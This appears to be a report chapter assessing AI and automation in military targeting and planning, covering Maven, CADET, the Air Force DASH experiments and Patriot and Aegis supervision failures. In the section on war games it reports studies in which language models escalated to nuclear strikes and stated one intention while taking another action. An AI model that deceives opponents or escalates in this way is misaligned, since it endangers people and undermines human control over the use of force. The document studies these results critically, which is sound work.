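*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), a naval officer's master's thesis, proposed a design in which the computer would check and enforce all the rules of engagement and people's only role would be to override it. The design suits ballistic missiles better than most threats because few harmless objects behave like them. In other settings, rules of engagement often depend on terms such as "hostile intent", which somebody has to interpret.

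### Estimating harm to civilians

Before striking a planned target on land, American forces estimate the harm to civilians and civilian buildings nearby. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method in a 2009 instruction. It uses a fixed procedure for much of a life-and-death decision.

The analyst confirms the target's identity and checks whether any homes, schools or other civilian objects are within the distance at which the weapon could do harm. If there are none, the estimate is low and goes to the commander. If there are some, the analyst checks in increasingly detailed steps whether a smaller or more accurate weapon, a different fuse or another direction of attack would spare them. If civilian objects are still within range, the analyst estimates casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night.

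In an invented example, a workshop of 600 square metres remains within range. The table gives two people per 100 square metres by day and none at night, and the procedure assumes that the strike would kill or injure a quarter of them. The estimate is 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 casualties by day and none at night. The rules of engagement may require a higher authority to decide if the estimate exceeds a set number.

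Software can do most of this work, and consistency is one benefit. Two analysts with the same images and tables should reach the same figure, even if one of them badly wants the target destroyed.

The commander still has to decide whether to strike, weighing three expected casualties against the value of the target and the risk that it will have moved by nightfall. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the commander can't look up how much is excessive in a table. The estimate can also be consistently wrong, because it leaves out weapons that malfunction and people whose presence nobody knew about. If a family were sheltering in the workshop overnight without anyone's knowledge, the procedure would still estimate zero casualties.

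### Maven and the choice of targets

The Maven Smart System helps people find targets and choose what to strike them with. Its main supplier is the American software company Palantir. Maven relies heavily on learned models, whereas the military decision-support systems of the 1970s, the earliest of their kind, relied on hand-written decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*).

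CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses Palantir documents, Pentagon demonstrations and press reports to piece together how the system works. Maven brings drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces onto one map. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. Language models answer questions about the data and help develop courses of action.

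In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then orders the strike from the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the version the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, the request goes through the chain of command for approval. Both arrangements are decision support, and the armed force decides how senior the person giving the order must be.

The best argument for Maven is that there is more imagery than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Nobody watched some of the drone footage from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An image-recognition model can be useful for images that no analyst would have seen, even if it is not as good as a trained analyst.

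Maven also saves people the work of gathering data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures sound like a rough impression, and he has an interest in the project's success, but the Pentagon's AI chief similarly described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

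Probasco reports that in exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003. Probasco's team interviewed people who worked on Maven and attended an exercise, but she doesn't explain how performance was measured or whether the 20 did everything that the 2,000 had done. The corps was also firing at practice targets rather than fighting a war, and satellites, computers and communications had improved for 20 years. Maven probably does save a lot of staff, but the ratio of 100 to 1 isn't a reliable measure of its effect.

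Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two people had to examine every case. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people validate the labels, but it cites no test of quality. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty to dismiss a farm lorry that the software has labelled as a missile launcher, but it's very little time to judge the workshop in the previous example.

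American forces have since used Maven in the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

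NATO has its own version of Maven, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, although Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) dates the announcement to August. The magazine also reports that about 550 people used the system at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) states more precisely that the system met the technical requirements of NATO's operational command and, separately, was cleared to run on classified networks. Neither shows that a headquarters makes better decisions with Maven than without it.

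### Staff work at the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its personnel can use commercial language models, at first Google's Gemini, to draft and summarise documents and do research. Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told a congressional subcommittee in May 2026 that the question was now how to extend military AI to more than three million users, rather than whether it worked. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the French Army has developed its own language model, Berthier, for staff officers.

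Access to these tools has not yet changed the work much. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, writes that staff there still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices essentially as their predecessors did in 1956. He divides a staff task into five stages (original requirement, assignment, analysis, finished product and implementation) and uses a project he was once assigned to show which stages software could take over.

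The project was meant to merge several streams of intelligence and operational reports into one decision-support tool. A deputy head of department signed the order for it a few days before leaving office, and the order listed no contact. Software could have asked for the missing details, but Canter wants a person to remain responsible for every task. The order then went to several wrong offices, each of which held it for days, so it reached Canter weeks late. He is confident that software would route orders better, because organisation charts and regulations set out who handles what. Assigning a task is mostly a rule-based decision, and the software can refer the exceptions to a person.

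Analysis was harder because the project proposed something new. Canter thinks staff should frame such a problem themselves before they consult a language model, or they may be unable to explain their own conclusions. The Air Force has begun to test how much of this kind of work models can do in planning experiments. The project's proposed product depended on technical systems that didn't exist, and no office was responsible for following it up. Software can collect progress reports, Canter writes, but "it can't force people to care". He believes automation would have improved parts of the process without saving the project, and that too much automation might have made a bad idea look official.

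Canter attributes the slow change to agencies' lack of shared concepts for using the tools on a large scale. Classified networks, which are cut off from other systems, also make the tools harder to install. Strategic tasks tend to be ambiguous, and some arrive only partly defined. This account rests on one insider's experience, and he reports no trial of the routing software he recommends. But it fits Simon's distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions. The Pentagon has fixed procedures for moving a paper from office to office, but the paper may deal with a problem that nobody there has seen before.

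### How much of an officer's job could AI affect?

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, estimates in *AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (March 2026) that AI could affect between 25 and 64 per cent of the work in each U.S. Army specialty it examined.

The Army has 177 officer specialties but no standard list of the tasks in each. SCSP therefore matched 131 of them to civilian jobs in a U.S. Department of Labor database, which rates the importance and complexity of 41 activities, such as "getting information", in each job. It considered 81 of the matches strong and 50 partial. From existing AI products and published uses, it judged that AI could affect 23 of the activities, up to a certain level of complexity. Each specialty's score is then

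$$\text{AI impact}=\frac{\sum_{\text{affected}}2^{\,I-2}}{\sum_{\text{all}}2^{\,I-2}}$$

where $I$ is an activity's importance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the calculation leaves out activities rated below 2. Suppose that a job has three activities, rated 4, 3 and 2. Their weights are 4, 2 and 1, so if AI affects only the one rated 3, the score is 2/7, or 29 per cent.

SCSP describes this percentage as the share of an officer's daily workload that AI could affect, but the formula weights activities by importance and doesn't measure the hours spent on them. An officer whose specialty scores 40 per cent might save far less than 40 per cent of the working day, or more. The score also doesn't separate rule-based work from judgement, because the affected activities include "making decisions and solving problems" of moderate complexity.

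Matching military specialties to civilian jobs creates further problems. Some matches are close, since a military urologist does much the same work as a civilian one, but SCSP also matched the Army's test and evaluation officers to non-destructive testing specialists, who inspect materials and structures for flaws. The Army has separate codes for trained and untrained operations analysts, and SCSP matched both to the same civilian job, so the method can't distinguish them.

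The 25 per cent at the bottom of the range comes from officers' own ratings, not from the matching. Infantry and artillery officers have no close civilian counterpart, so SCSP recruited some through LinkedIn and asked them to rate the activities. Eleven infantry officers supplied the peacetime figure of 25 per cent, and eight supplied a wartime figure of 33 per cent. The wartime figure for artillery officers, 40 per cent, comes from two people.

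SCSP suggests that AI could matter more in war because gathering information becomes more important and soldiers keep their tasks simple under pressure. Its score measures only importance and complexity, not whether the data will still be reliable once an enemy tries to corrupt them, so the finding may not contradict Lindsay's argument that war is a poor place for automation. SCSP recommends checking whether the greater supply of data in peacetime cancels out the difference between war and peace. It calls its results directional, and because it left out AI agents, its figures may already be too low for some desk jobs.

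The case for freeing staff time is more convincing when it concerns particular tasks. SCSP cites a RAND study which found that company commanders and their deputies routinely worked more than 12 hours a day. It wants them to spend less time formatting slides and answering requests for data, and more time planning field exercises and training their teams, as the second half of the proposal requires. Automation alone won't bring about that change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that the assumption that such technology makes organisations more efficient rests on "a series of contestable beliefs about technology". SCSP also sees a danger that higher headquarters will fill the time saved by passing down more of their own work.

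## Can machines now do the planning and judgement as well?

The proposal to automate rules and train people for the rest assumes that something will be left for people to do. Gorry and Morton described how stock control passed from well-paid managers to a formula, and the same could happen to military planning. How far it has already happened differs across three parts of the work. A planner has to check that a plan is feasible, such as whether the aircraft carry enough fuel to reach the target and return. The planner also has to predict what will happen, including how the enemy will respond. And somebody has to choose the aims, which means deciding what results are worth having and what to risk for them.

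In experiments, software now matches or beats people at much of the first task. The evidence on prediction is more limited and comes mainly from games against simulated opponents. Few experiments have tested the choice of aims.

### CADET, an early planning program

The U.S. Army was paying for planning software by the late 1990s. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes one such program, CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), which filled in the details of a battle plan. The commander supplied a sketch and a short statement listing 2 to 20 large tasks, such as an attack along a certain road to destroy an enemy battalion. CADET broke these into as many as 500 smaller actions, assigned each to a unit, worked out routes and timings, and estimated losses and fuel and ammunition use. It also estimated how the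 enemy would react and added counter-moves, and the whole process took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

The researchers compared CADET with human staff on five brigade attacks from past exercises, for which staff officers had written timetables of actions by hand. CADET produced timetables for the same attacks, and a retired officer corrected at most 3 per cent of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, then graded the timetables without knowing who or what had made them. In case the judges were biased for or against computers, the researchers also made disguised copies, adding spelling mistakes to CADET's work and tidying up the officers'.

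On a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical quality, CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4. Each timetable took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and about 16 with a human staff. The 16-hour figure is an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises, but the saving would still be very large even if the true figure were half that.

The claim of equal quality is weaker. Nine judges read four timetables each, which makes 18 readings for each side, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2. The margin of error on the difference is therefore roughly

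$$1.96 \times 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18}+\tfrac{1}{18}} \approx 1.3$$

CADET's timetables could have been one and a half grades worse than the officers', or one grade better, without the experiment reliably detecting the difference. In a second trial, two teams of eight officers completed a whole planning cycle, one by hand and the other with CADET and other software aids. The quality of their work was again similar, and the team with software finished much faster.

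Both trials left the main idea of the plan to people. Kott and colleagues deliberately did not design CADET to invent a strategy, and they say its output depends heavily on the quality of the commander's sketch. After the commander had chosen the aim, CADET checked feasibility and made rough predictions about losses and enemy moves.

They also noticed that officers had difficulty reading CADET's timetables, even though the format was familiar. Their explanation is that such a table works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is much less useful for following somebody else's. An officer who approves a machine's plan has to follow reasoning that is not their own.

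### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of experiments with newer software under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided the process of command into 52 decisions. In each of the first three rounds, software teams had a week or two to build a tool for one of these decisions. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, used the tools.

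| Round | Decision for which teams built tools |
|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system should strike a given target |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which supporting actions the strike needs, and when |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence |
| DASH, July 2026 | Which action to take against a target, and by which course of action |

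The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster in DASH 1. The project head told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the tools' errors were "on par with human error".

DASH 2 was difficult because a battle manager may need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them, all at the same time. Six companies and a military team watched crews do this without help and then built their tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes.

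That works out at 0.8 seconds per plan for the machines and 320 for the people, a ratio of 400 to 1. But the colonel in charge told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster, and an airman who took part said the task took about ten minutes without software. Nobody has explained how these figures can be reconciled. They may measure different things, such as the time to produce a list and the time to reach a decision. The machines were faster by any of these measures, so the quality of the plans matters more than the exact ratio.

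Some of the plans wouldn't have worked. The general's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not detect the target. Only someone who knows the weapon would notice the mistake, and in that respect it is worse than an absurd plan. But the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, who evidently made mistakes too. One company's tool produced recommendations that were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and the department says a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent.

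If each plan had a 70 per cent chance of working and errors were independent, at least one of ten plans would almost certainly work ($1-0.3^{10}$), but the chance that all ten would work is about 3 per cent ($0.7^{10}$). Ten plans are therefore very useful to an officer who can recognise a good one, while an officer who can't and picks at random has a 30 per cent chance of ordering one that fails. Checking ten plans at a minute each would take as long as the airman said the whole task took by hand, although the officer would have more options to choose from. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, which is more than any officer would read.

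The weather mistake was one of feasibility, and a rule such as "no infrared weapons through cloud" would prevent it. Once somebody has noticed the gap and written the rule, the case no longer needs judgement. The general expected later versions to include factors like weather, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't. In this sense, each correction leaves less for people to do, though people had to find the gap.

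The software also helped devise options. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew, but he had no training in using one. Software that can suggest such alternatives has an advantage over a tired or specialised planner. CADET, which took its main idea from the commander, didn't offer this advantage.

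### The best tool and a typical crew

DASH 3 produced the result that most challenges the proposal. The tools had to plan a set of connected actions to support a strike, or solve problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article from January 2026, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

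The Air Force wrote the scenario, ran the experiment and graded the plans, and it hopes to develop the tools further, so it wasn't a disinterested judge. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports how many plans the graders saw, or whether they knew which came from a machine. The judges in the CADET experiment didn't know which plans came from a machine.

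The accounts also don't define "viable" exactly. Henley says the tools took into account risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and geographical routes. In its invitation to companies, carried on the tender site BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it would assess speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. All of this concerns whether a force could carry out the plan and whether the plan made tactical sense, not whether the strike was worth making. The simulation didn't fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, and the organisers added it by hand as airfield closures and delays.

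The comparison is between the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, and people in general, at 48 per cent. The best of a group can owe its place partly to luck. Suppose six tools each produce valid plans 80 per cent of the time. If graders check 20 plans from each, the top score will average about 91 per cent, and someone who saw only that score would overrate the tool. The best human crew in DASH 3 presumably also beat 48 per cent, but the Air Force hasn't published that crew's score or the tools' average.

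For a buyer, comparing the best tool with a typical crew may still be right, because an armed force can give every headquarters a copy of the best tool but not its best crew. That holds only if the tool wins again on new problems. The kind of luck in the example also couldn't explain a gap of 49 percentage points.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the Air Force set up the test. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that it deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Participants worked under deliberate time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems. They first read some 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and many forgot parts of it. The tools had the same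 documents and could use every line. The company with the winning tool had also reformatted spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand, so its 97 per cent score partly reflects the work of the people who prepared the inputs.

In DASH 3, the software did better than people in a situation that was new to them. This goes against the common view, which Cummings's levels support, that people do best when the situation is new. But the documents contained the facts needed to solve the problem, and the difficulty lay in remembering and combining them quickly. That is closer to the plentiful data in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table than to a war in which an enemy has hidden or changed the facts. The experiment is good evidence that a situation can be unfamiliar to people without being hard for machines, so an armed force should stop judging how hard a situation is for machines by how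 unfamiliar it is to people.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. A participating lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. Her estimate and the 97 per cent could both be right, since a workable plan can still need improvement.

### Joining the steps together

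If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught its errors, the whole plan would be right only about 67 per cent of the time ($0.97^{13}$). This calculation treats errors as independent, which real ones wouldn't be, and a later step might expose an earlier mistake. But a high score on one step doesn't show that the whole plan would be as reliable, so the Air Force's next experiment was sensible.

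In May 2026 it ran a larger version, MASH, in which one company's tool passed its results to another's. The tools recommended actions against a target, ranked the weapons and other means of carrying them out, and added the support each would need. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could do five or six. The article describes a large rise in the volume and quality of plans during the second week but gives no figures. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way and that early trends in speed resembled those of previous rounds. MASH shows that tools from different companies can work together, but it hasn't yet shown how often the final plan is right.

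The July 2026 round doesn't settle this either. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability. The scenario did change the rules of engagement while the crew was working, which is a useful test of whether a tool can keep up with such changes. Ohlund said that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Those problems come closer to judgement in the sense of deciding what matters, but they will also be harder to grade. Whether saving fuel justifies greater risk to a crew may depend on the commander, and a percentage of valid plans doesn't reflect that.

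### Answering questions from a manual

A Brazilian Air Force study of language models tested whether they could answer questions from a manual, a more basic task than planning. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system that works without an internet connection, as classified work often requires. A search program finds relevant passages in the manual, and a language model uses them to answer. The researchers gave the system a ten-question multiple-choice test and gave the same test, with the manual open, to four analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance images.

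Three analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight. The system also got eight, so it matched the weakest analyst, though the paper's summary describes this as matching "the human score". It took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, compared with an average of 26.5 for the analysts. When it also had to write a short justification, which an officer would need in order to check its answers, it still scored eight but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the 15 minutes the fourth analyst took.

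In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) asked three fighter pilots to rate a similar tool's answers to five questions about one chapter of a published air combat manual. Their average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the language model. All three pilots gave every model a 3 on the question about a particular formation's weaknesses, which suggests that the tool's search had missed the relevant passage, a problem that a better language model wouldn't have fixed.

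These two tiny studies used small models that fit on one computer, far behind the strongest models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the limits of AI. They do show a practical problem for forces that must keep their systems offline, since the model an officer can use may be years behind the best one. Looking up a rule, even quickly and correctly, is still rule-based work, and neither study tested whether a model could predict an enemy's move or decide what to do.

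### Predicting an opponent

War games do require this, because each side's best move depends on what the other will do. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that a German project simulated about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. This is evidence against language models as tacticians, but not against machines in general, since the specialised agents are also software.

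In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight imaginary nations over 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models they tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and often built up arms against the other nations. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the choices depended at least partly on how a company had trained its model.

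Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention.

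The models were impressive predictors, but their choices were alarming. They reasoned about what the opponent believed, judged whether its threats were credible, and sometimes announced one action so that they could take another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, and at most it reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, so a tester who had tried only open-ended games would have approved a system that behaved very differently under a deadline.

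In Payne's games, the models predicted well but did not judge well. It is unclear how far this reflects a fixed tendency in the models, because the games rewarded territory and resolve, nothing real was at stake, and human players didn't face the same games under the same conditions. Payne argues that such simulations need calibrating against what is known about human reasoning. Newer models may also behave differently. But an armed force that wanted to let a model choose its aims would have to show that the model chose well under pressure, and these results give it no reason to assume so.

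### Deciding what matters

The published DASH results don't measure whether software can judge what is important. An intelligence officer with 40 reports and five minutes of the commander's time has to make that judgement. If a language model prepared the briefing instead, it could get every fact right but leave out the one report that should have changed the plan. Checking each sentence against its source would reveal no error. Someone would have to read all 40 reports to find the omission, which is the work the model was meant to save.

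Testers could give the same reports to several experienced officers and compare the model's choices with theirs. If the officers disagreed among themselves, the score would depend on whose priorities the testers adopted. They probably would disagree, since Kott and colleagues found that their judges had very different opinions of the same timetable.

Language models also tend to favour their own output when they grade it against other work. This is a problem if the model that wrote DASH's thousands of plans also picks the best one. A separate program could check fuel, range and weather, which are matters of fact. But when two feasible plans put different people at risk, the Air Force still leaves the final decision to an officer, for reasons that may hold even if a machine would score higher.

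## What has happened when people supervised automated systems in war?

Giving an officer the final say protects people only if the officer can tell when the machine is wrong and has time to intervene. Four wartime cases are relevant: the U.S. Army's Patriot missiles in Iraq, the U.S. Navy's Aegis in the Persian Gulf, Israeli targeting software in Gaza, and Maven in the American war with Iran. These cases are good evidence of how supervision fails, but poor evidence of how often it does, because investigators study disasters and people rarely write reports about errors that an operator caught in time.

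### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them, and a small crew controls the launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats but an operator must authorise firing, so Patriot works as a decision-support system. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which is supervisory control.

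John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer from the main contractor where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles.

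That logic suited Safeguard, which would have fired at the edge of space in a nuclear war, with few friendly objects nearby and a very high tolerance for mistakes. Patriot fires lower down, in air that it shares with airliners and allied jets. The same rule, "fire on incoming missiles", is harder to apply there because it is much harder to establish whether an object is a missile. In automatic mode, the crew also had few chances to influence an engagement.

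Hawley's early studies indicated that the automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the system far too much after the war. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had warned against this course in a 1992 paper, and a specialist who investigated the events of 2003 later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

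### "Bring your launchers to ready"

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which Patriot wrongly classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted an additional check before any further launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire a missile until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In principle, this put a human decision back into the process.

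The second shootdown happened under the new procedure. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, wanted them prepared in case they had to fire and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become available fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected place and picked up a U.S. Navy F-18 instead.

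The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. This is hard to call bad judgement, because the director never chose to shoot at anything. The standby procedure had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and only someone who remembered how a switch was set at another unit would have noticed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

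The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, such strict supervision would have done harm too.

Two wrong engagements in 11 may sound like a machine that is wrong 18 per cent of the time. But the 11 include only the occasions when Patriot fired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly aircraft made 10,000 flights through its coverage, that it mistook one in 5,000 of them for a missile, and that it also detected nine real missiles. Then

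$$P(\text{friendly}\mid\text{engagement})=\frac{10{,}000\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}}{10{,}000\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}+9}=\frac{2}{11}$$

The machine would have classified 99.98 per cent of objects correctly. A crew that watched it for weeks would have very good reason to trust it, but would be wrong to trust it that much when it proposed to fire. With so few engagements, the true share could also be almost anywhere between 2 and 52 per cent.

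### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley concludes that when a crew is poorly trained, an automated system is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew has formal power to override it. To stop a wrong shot, an operator has to notice that something is odd, understand the classification well enough to doubt it, and act within seconds.

The same can happen when a person has to approve each engagement. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the friendly-fire incidents, and a person confirmed firing on a wrongly identified track. So moving a weapon from supervisory control to decision support may do very little to make it safer.

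The Army had made the problem worse after 1991 by cutting crews' training and putting less experienced people in the control stations. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which got crews certified for duty without teaching them much about the system. Hawley says this made the operators brittle in the same sense as the algorithms, since both coped with the cases somebody had written down and failed on others. The Army automated the routine work and then trained people in routines, which is close to the opposite of what the proposal to automate rules and train judgement recommends.

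After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two shootdowns to its training and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But by Hawley's account in 2017, it had not lengthened training much and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. When operational tests departed from the script, crews made similar mistakes again.

More training may not be enough either. The general in charge of Army air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be. This is a harder problem for the proposal than a course that is too short, because a force can lengthen a course. Hawley doesn't oppose automation and accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving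 each shot.

Hawley had warned the Army for years, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found a series of human and machine failures. Kahn and colleagues report that the board faulted the displays, software and operating procedures as well as the training, so a better-trained crew would still have had a poor display and a misleading procedure.

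### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of later analysis, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew had instead reported a descending military aircraft.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. If an attacker had been approaching, the crew could have been killed while waiting to be certain.

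Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation. That label may not fit, because nothing in their account suggests that the crew saw the correct information and refused to believe it.

The crew seem to have misread the system, a problem that calls for a clearer display and practice under stress. Crews that distrust a good system need experience of its being right instead.

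Aegis had only identified the aircraft and tracked its path, so even if it was right, that doesn't show it should have decided whether to fire. Whether it would have fired by itself depends on the conditions the captain set in his doctrine statements. If a statement covered only objects flying lower and faster than any airliner, Aegis would not have fired on Flight 655, but with a looser one it might have. A more modest use of automation would have been to compare the crew's reports with the radar data and sound an alarm when somebody reported a climbing aircraft as descending.

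### How the Army and the Navy ran similar systems

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things, which is why Kahn and colleagues use them to compare the two services.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic setting | Fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | The same |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 | People make the decisions where possible |
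| Identifying an object | Crews tended to accept the computer's answer | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills and fast reactions | Parts of the system may fail, and the sailors are responsible |
| Best-known failure | Firing on a false identification | Firing despite a correct one |

They conclude that an organisation's rules and training can lead people to trust an automated system too much or too little, and that neither service's approach rules out disaster. This is plausible, but the comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and a battery on land works in different conditions from a ship. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism also comes from a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is a poor guide to how the Navy had trained that crew.

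In the manual, the Navy told sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty and that they should send other aircraft to look at the contact. If time was short and the right reply still hadn't come, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Even a service that distrusts its machines has to decide what a crew should do when it can't identify a contact. That decision weighs the risk to the crew against the risk to strangers, and the Navy had made it before the aircraft appeared.

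### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

An air defence crew has little time because a missile may be about to hit it. Staff who choose targets for an air campaign can often take longer, so if they approve a target in seconds, it is usually because their organisation wants a lot of targets.

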